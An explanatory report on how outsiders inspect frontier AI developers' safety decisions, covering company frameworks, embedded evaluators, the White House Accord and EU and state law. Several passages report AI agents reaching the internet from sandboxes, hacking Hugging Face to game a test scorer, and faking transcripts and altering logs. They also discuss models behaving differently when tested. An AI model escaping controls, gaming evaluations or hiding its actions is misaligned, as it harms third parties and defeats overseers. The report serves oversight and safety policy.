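# Outside Inspection of AI Companies' Safety Decisions: Design and Effects

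## Safety decisions inside AI companies and who may look at them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. Before selling a model, the company makes safety decisions, such as whether to continue training it, who may use it and what protections it needs. It makes most of these alone, on evidence that outsiders rarely see. In an outside inspection, people from another organisation examine that evidence by reading records, testing unreleased models or interviewing staff, and form their own judgement. At OpenAI the practice goes back to 2023, when outside groups tested GPT-4 before its release. By November 2026 the company had agreed to let a team of outsiders work on its premises for months. These evaluators can look and report but cannot give orders, so the effect of their findings depends on who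 inside the company has that power.

A company's safety decisions roughly follow the life of a model. The company decides whether to start a training run, in which thousands of processors adjust the model over weeks or months, and later whether to continue it. It decides whether to let its own employees use the model before the public can. It judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own policy requires further safeguards or review. It decides whether to release the model, and whether to release it to everybody or to selected customers. It may pause at any point. When something goes wrong, it decides whom to tell.

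### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the basic process for safety decisions at the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI tracks three abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. In the Critical case, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

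OpenAI staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group considers all the evidence, not only the test scores, and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then reviews a report on the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording.

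At OpenAI, only the board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one. The committee became an independent board committee in September 2024 under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee gets its information from company leadership and from regular contact with the safety and security teams. Its members therefore learn most of what they know from people who work for the chief executive, which is one reason such a committee might want to hear directly from an outside inspector.

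This chain fits release decisions best, and the rules for earlier stages were looser until recently. The 2025 framework required safeguards against a disobedient model before large-scale internal use, but only for models with High cyber ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to advance from research to use by employees, and another to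 advance from there to outside users. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it is unclear how many it actually sees.

Teams well below a company's leadership can pause work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to breach a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

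OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets out how it handles incidents. Response teams classify and investigate an incident, and OpenAI then determines whether the law requires it to report the incident and whether it should tell anyone else. The procedure does not name an officer or committee to make the final decision on disclosure.

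Outsiders first saw the Critical rule in use in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical ability in cyberattack, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the judgement on 1 September. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause was already over, so it seems to have begun before the Astra finding. OpenAI's largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, but Astra workloads that met a stricter security standard continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

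Whether OpenAI's partial pause satisfied a rule that calls for a halt depends on whether the company had already specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. Determining that would require the internal record. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but eleven days after the August finding it was still announcing future changes. In its public account of the pause, OpenAI does not say who ordered it or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

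### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July. It is built largely around written risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose and explains why it thinks the benefits of training or deploying them justify the risk.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy as committing the company to stop training at a certain level of ability unless it could be certain of safety. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what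 it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic (2026) added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

Inspectors must now judge the quality of an argument, whereas under the old rule they could ask whether the model had crossed the line and whether training had stopped.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same announcement that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it would not rely on that determination alone. Under its current policy, Anthropic itself decides whether the equivalent threshold has been met. The threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers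 at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Two bodies can check Anthropic's safety decisions: the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both must approve a decision to proceed when it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Version 3.2 of the policy then gave the Trust a right to regular briefings, a power to request outside review of risk reports, and a veto over Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These added powers concern who scrutinises a decision and don't let the Trust make it.

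OpenAI also has a marginal-risk clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it admits this publicly, that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and that it stays more protective than the rival. A competitor's conduct can therefore affect safety decisions at both companies, and an outsider would have particular reason to examine how the company assessed that conduct.

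### Inspectors and what they can do

An inspection right entitles an outside body, by contract, pledge or law, to see a company's non-public records, systems or staff. Command is the power to order or forbid an operational step, such as starting a training run. In current AI inspection, bodies with inspection rights nearly always lack command.

Suppose OpenAI wants its employees to use an unreleased model with tools that can reach the internet. An evaluator, an outside body that tests models or assesses risks, would look for dangerous behaviour, though not necessarily against a fixed standard. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Six staff from Apollo, which specialises in detecting models that covertly work against their developers, are to spend four months inside OpenAI. One question they will study is whether models try to subvert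 their controls during internal use. They are called embedded evaluators because they work within the company and have access to its internal systems.

An auditor checks a company's claims or controls against a stated standard. The auditor might take OpenAI's claim that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, agree on a definition of adequate monitoring, and compare a sample of sessions with the monitoring logs. A regulator, a public authority applying a law, would ask whether the law permits this use or requires a report of it, and could impose any penalty the law provides. The evaluator, auditor and regulator all need an inspection right to see the logs. OpenAI's leadership, subject to its board, would still decide whether employees may use the model, unless a statute allowed the regulator to forbid it.

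Inspectors also differ from the company's own safety staff and are not meant to replace them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that internal teams know their systems better, while outsiders bring independence, a fresh perspective and sometimes rare expertise.

### From early tests to the summer of 2026

Many of these arrangements are recent. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. That December, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its framework, which also included a plan to coordinate outside auditing. In September 2024, OpenAI reported research agreements with the British and American government institutes for AI safety.

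Outside testing grew over the same period. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), external groups tested GPT-5 in 2025 for its ability to act alone for long periods, deceive, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Some tested versions with fewer safety restrictions, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For the open model gpt-oss, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how far a malicious user could push the model, and OpenAI changed the method in response. This work was useful, but OpenAI decided when it took place. Under its 2025 framework, the company turns to third parties when it judges that deeper testing is warranted and when such testing is "available and feasible".

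In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be offline and had entered outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented the OpenAI case with the research group Redwood Research and later investigated Anthropic's. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, still in training, exploited a flaw in network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days,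 according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Why testing the finished model misses much of the risk

In these cases the danger arose inside the companies, during training and testing. A tester who receives the final version shortly before launch arrives after that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the sequence of events supports it. Apollo also worries about harms that leave no trace in the product on sale. For example, a misaligned model, one whose aims depart from its developer's, might set up an unauthorised copy of itself within the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

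Ordinary internal use has also caused problems, though milder ones. In July 2026, OpenAI described how an unreleased model had taken unwanted actions while working in the company's own systems. OpenAI built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying a small set of those sessions. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be of low severity.

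That replay points to a limit of testing a model, which cannot show whether anyone is monitoring it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth of the computing power that the monitored models consume, which gives a company under commercial pressure a constant reason to monitor less. An inspector may be able to find such gaps by reading the logs and questioning the engineers, but not by examining the model alone.

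Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term evaluation awareness for a model's capacity to distinguish a test from real use and to behave differently, perhaps more safely, in the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by the head of Apollo, reports awareness of 1 to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures give only a rough idea of the trend. More tellingly, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and fell when they added it. A clean result may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition that it is in a test. Access to training data, earlier versions and records of real use would give an inspector something to compare the result with.

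The final test is still useful because the finished model is the one customers can misuse, and its safeguards need testing as they will operate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed testing at intervals across a model's life instead of only at the end, for example when a model in training passes the previous best or when developers connect a released one to new tools. Inspecting the training run itself is harder. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own runs better than any outsider feasibly could. It argues that an outside body can specialise in detecting scheming, in which models covertly pursue goals of their own, and spread the effort over several developers. It acknowledges that this works only if such assessments become normal practice.

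After the summer, calls for inspection shifted from finished models to the companies building them. In September 2026, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records, frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and later that month several signed a White House accord that included external auditors. Both commitments were voluntary, and the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders would see.

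## Where the right to inspect comes from

Outsiders can inspect a frontier developer because the company has promised to admit them, has signed a contract with them, or is required by law to let them in. The source of the right matters mainly when a company no longer wants to be inspected. Most of the access that evaluators had by December 2026 rested on promises and contracts, whose terms the companies wrote or helped to write. The strongest law, the European Union's AI Act, has been backed by fines only since August 2026.

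### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the arrangement as ongoing, employee-like access for a third-party team such as METR. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The comparison makes the pledge look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator and the bank cannot remove them.

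Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should set standards together in the meantime, because laws take time to pass while AI advances quickly. Permanent evaluators would let each company check that the others were keeping to those standards.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that employee-like access was a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. His post was a few sentences long and left the details open, including how many evaluators would come and for how long.

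Neither pledge gave an outsider a legal claim. METR could not have sued Anthropic for refusing it access, since a promise to the public with nothing given in return is not normally a contract. American consumer-protection law may apply to a company that deceives the public about its practices, but such a case would punish the company for its statement without giving an evaluator access.

Anthropic acted on its pledge within five weeks. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's employee-like access had begun by 15 October. OpenAI took about nine weeks, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, and two groups that study the inner workings of models, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. He noted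 that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge.

Mowshowitz is a persistent critic of the AI companies, but anyone can check this observation against OpenAI's announcement. If he is right that OpenAI is retreating, it replaced a stricter promise with a looser one in about two months, and nobody had the standing to object. He concedes that the agreements may lead to full access.

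### The White House Accord

The looser promise is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which dates from 29 September. Its commitments fit on one page. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. President Trump signed the accord alongside Amodei and five other executives: Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

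The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, including four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems.
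2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal and external checkers and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The word "or" in the third layer lets companies choose between very different kinds of inspection. In September the signatories had no common standards for an auditor to apply and had only agreed to meet regularly and establish some. An evaluator doesn't need any. A company could therefore satisfy this layer with either a yearly check of selected controls or a resident team of researchers. Business Standard reports that the Accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

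Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her question is still valid.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes. A signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps a displeased White House. The text leaves open whether the four layers should become law "over time". Several executives who attended the meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, did not sign.

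Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that regular meetings at which rivals set common standards may attract antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Setting the shared standard that an auditor would check companies against therefore carries a legal risk.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. Each company also "will aim" to have a committee of its own board meet by the end of January to review its compliance with the Accord.

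### Contracts and what ends them

A contract turns a promise of access into terms that specify who the evaluator is, what it may see, for how long, and who may publish what. One company may grant very different rights to different partners. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers at Anthropic. In the lowest, SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, does narrow reviews and needs the company's approval before publishing. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has access similar to an employee's.

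An evaluator's access under a contract ends when the term runs out and the company doesn't offer another, or when one side uses a termination clause. The first embedded pilot at OpenAI, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, lasted from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Apollo Research's current term is four months. An evaluator whose term has ended has no right to return, whatever it found.

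In the summer pilot, the two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and the company later told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A contract with a right of follow-up would have let them do so. According to the same report, companies are cautious partly because they fear that evaluators will pass proprietary information to competitors. That is an understandable reason to keep first contracts short, but it weakens as evaluators build a record of keeping secrets.

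An evaluator can enforce a contract in court, but the usual remedy doesn't suit this kind of breach. Courts usually award money to cover what the injured party lost, and an evaluator that a company locks out early has lost little money. The harm falls on the public, which is not a party to the contract. An evaluator also has little reason to sue a company whose cooperation it will need next year. Its best protection is probably a clause that lets it announce that the company has ended or restricted the work. Without one, outsiders might never learn that an inspection had stopped.

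### Government testers who have to ask

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, are government bodies, but neither has a statutory power to demand access to a model. They can ask developers for early access, versions with fewer safeguards, or technical help, and developers can legally refuse.

The American centre's agreements go back to the Biden administration. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release. Microsoft has agreed to this government testing but has not signed the Accord's commitment to an outside auditor.

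In June Trump ordered a wider scheme for reviewing advanced models. The signed order gave the government 30 days for its review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The length of the window limits what testers can do, and the scheme is voluntary. Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the document, so companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having read the rules.

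These arrangements are still useful because a government tester may know about threats from classified sources, and companies have reasons to stay on good terms with it. But the testers' position is closer to METR's than to a tax inspector's.

### What European law can compel

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Four articles of the Act set out how the European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

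Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The provider must answer, and risks a fine if its answer is false, incomplete or misleading.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access through the model's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A group like METR or Apollo could in theory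 return to a company as the Commission's appointee, with access rights that the company had not written.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers. These requests are close to orders, because under Article 101 a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, access or measures faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider may challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

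Most of the gaps concern model development. These articles cover documents, information and technical access, but they give no power to enter offices or to embed evaluators in a company for months. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, once a provider places a systemic-risk model on the European market, the provider's duties cover the model's whole life, including training. The legal status of a model that a company keeps for its own engineers is therefore uncertain, even though internal models caused the worst incidents of the summer.

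The Commission spent the year before August 2026 mostly on preparation. In July 2025 it published those guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts had drafted to help providers show compliance. Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to using independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless a comparable model has already proved safe enough or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission told signatories that it would work with them informally during the first year. It has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, so any record of fines covers just a few months.

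### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to use any. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

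SB 53 does not send inspectors into companies, but it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty once the company includes it there. The company chooses the wording, though, and because the law penalises it for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. This looks like what happened at OpenAI, according to a comparison of its two frameworks by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the company's restructuring. The older Preparedness Framework provides for work with third parties on evaluations and on stress-testing safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which is meant to satisfy SB 53, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The group regards the newer document as a diluted version of the older one.

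New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. Lawfare notes that it has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring singles out Illinois as the state that demands safety audits. The auditor's access comes from the company's legal duty to be audited, but how much the auditor learns will depend on the audit standard and on what counts as independence. The first compulsory audits would also come after the period that worried Amodei, who feared in September 2026 that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within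 six to twelve months.

Crowell & Moring describes new Californian laws, from the autumn of 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors. The ideas came from two bills. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. In those versions, both bills addressed who may claim to be a competent auditor and left other laws to decide whether a developer must admit one. Desai asks a similar question about the Accord.

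Congress could change all of this. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. Amodei wants something stronger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises an earlier essay in which he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency able to block or pull dangerous models, much as American aviation authorities certify aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing.

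A company that has already admitted evaluators gains if its rivals must do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The bigger danger to the state laws is that Congress could override them, which is called federal preemption. A weak federal act could cancel the Illinois audits before they start. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Amodei opposes broad preemption and presents his principles as a minimum.

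### The attorneys general and OpenAI

One American arrangement, which came from charity law, combines the power to inspect with the power to give orders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for 20 concessions. California's are in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection.

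When directors of the new corporation make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the corporation develops and releases models, and can require it to reduce risks, including by halting a release. The corporation must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

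The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain describes this testimony as encouraging, but says the public knows little about when or why the committee acted.

But Not For Private Gain also found that, in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation it oversees. The agreements required a second separate director within a year of the restructuring, and after ten months OpenAI had not yet named one. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that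 sets the limits of the committee's authority.

The committee is therefore a strong check, because it can stop a release, but only partly an outside one, because most of its parent board also sits on the company's board. The attorneys general are further outside the company. They supervise charities, can investigate them and can go to court, but they are unlikely to notice a problem in a training run unless somebody tells them.

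### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who may inspect | What they may demand | If the company refuses | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges, September 2026 | Evaluators whom the company admits | Nothing by right; the company promised employee-like access | Public criticism, possibly a consumer-protection case | The company |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Nothing by right; the companies agreed to an assessment of their controls | Public criticism and White House displeasure | Any signatory, for itself |
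| Evaluator contracts, such as METR's or Apollo's | The evaluator named in the contract | What the contract lists | A claim for breach, which evaluators have little reason to bring | Expiry, or a party using the contract's terms |
| UK and US government testing | The UK AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; they request models and information | No legal penalty | The company or the government |
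| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents, information and model access, possibly including source code | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU legislators |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | State agencies, from documents | Published frameworks and incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York | The state legislature, or Congress by preemption |
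| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | An annual audit from 2028 | A breach of state law | The state legislature, or Congress by preemption |
| Attorney-general agreements with OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee; the attorneys general | Oversight of safety decisions, measures up to a halted release, an annual public report | Legal action by the attorneys general | Not OpenAI acting alone |

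### What a fine of 3% deters

The European fine is the largest financial penalty in the table. Its maximum, three per cent of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. A company that took in €20 billion last year would risk a fine of up to €600 million, while a Californian penalty of $1 million would equal less than half an hour of its revenue.

A maximum fine of eleven days' revenue is enough to make a company comply with an ordinary request for documents. Answering one might occupy some lawyers and engineers for a few weeks, and no sensible company would risk hundreds of millions of euros to avoid that. The fine may not be enough when a company expects an evaluation to delay an important release. Suppose the new model would raise daily revenue by a fifth. Each day of delay then costs a fifth of a day's revenue, so the maximum fine equals the cost of about 55 days' delay, or about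 27 days' if the company sees only an even chance of paying the maximum. Looking at the fine alone, refusing is cheaper than waiting if the delay would be longer than that.

Growth weakens the deterrent further, because Article 101 bases the fine on the preceding year's turnover. For a company whose revenue has tripled since then, 3% of the old figure is less than four days of current revenue, and the 55 days shrink to about 18. The deterrent may be stronger for a company like Google. If turnover includes advertising and everything else it sells, the fine could be very large compared with what it earns from AI.

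The fine is also a single payment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the Commission can impose daily penalties until a company complies. Article 101 has no equivalent, so a rich company might treat the fine as the price of keeping an evaluator out. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could make refusal more expensive. If Europe supplied a quarter of a company's revenue, losing that market would cost more than the maximum fine after about 44 days. The threat works only if companies believe the Commission would take away a model that European businesses rely on.

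## What inspectors may see, and how much they can read

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act mentions a model's programming interface and its source code together, but they allow very different inspections. Through the interface, an inspector can question the model and read its answers. With access to the code and the systems around it, the inspector can find out whether the company's monitors were running on the day something went wrong. There are several levels of access between these two, and each lets outsiders check a kind of claim they would otherwise have to take on trust.

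Nobody has settled how much access an inspector needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

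### From the public interface to the company's servers

At the lowest level of access, the inspector uses the product as a customer would. This is enough to test a claim about the product's behaviour, such as that it refuses to help make a nerve agent. One answer that helps disproves the claim, but a thousand refusals don't prove it, because a cleverer attack might still succeed.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes the limits of audits in which the auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. Most audits of leading models worked this way at the time. The paper compares this "black-box" access with "white-box" access, which lets auditors examine and alter the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. Much of the access evaluators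 have negotiated since then is outside-the-box.

The next step is the raw chain of thought, which companies often withhold from customers. It lets an inspector check claims about why a model did something. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an observer who saw only their actions could easily have taken the attack for a theft of test answers. Investigators who read the reasoning found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Guarding the answers better would not have removed that motive. But a model might leave its reasons out of its chain of thought.

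Inspectors may also see unreleased models and checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Without access to an unreleased model, outsiders can't check a company's claim that its employees can use it safely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models with raw reasoning, so that METR could assess the danger from agents working inside the companies. With checkpoints, an inspector can also test whether a bad behavior disappeared during training or was never there, and estimate when it began.

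Private documents and data let an inspector check the evidence behind a company's conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how employees used the models. Anthropic published only summaries of the results, so an ordinary reader could follow the argument but not check the evidence for it.

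Training data belongs at this step too. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off. He argues that only the training data and logs can show whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. If it did, the good score is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

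Inspectors need to interview staff to check whether a company follows its official procedures, because documents only describe what those procedures are. For example, OpenAI expects teams to stop an activity when they cannot explain an alarm within 30 minutes, and the people who work with that rule know whether teams follow it. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it used internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

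Messages between colleagues show what people knew at the time, while interviews reveal only what people remember and are willing to tell an outsider. If a company claims that nobody warned it about a problem before a release, an inspector who can search its internal messages can test the claim. An inspector who can only conduct interviews has to hope that anyone who gave a warning comes forward.

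The last step is access to the code and infrastructure, which lets an inspector check that records are complete and that safeguards were running. Records alone may not be enough. In the Hugging Face case, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Greenblatt counts more than 96 transcripts with false outputs of this kind, over 7% of those the investigators had, although the ones they saw were harmless trials that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but not the ones from which OpenAI drew its transcripts. Access to the servers lets an inspector go back to the source of the transcripts instead of trusting the company about where they came from.

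Real arrangements skip some levels of access, so the order is only approximate. For example, researchers may study a model's internals without interviewing the engineers who trained it.

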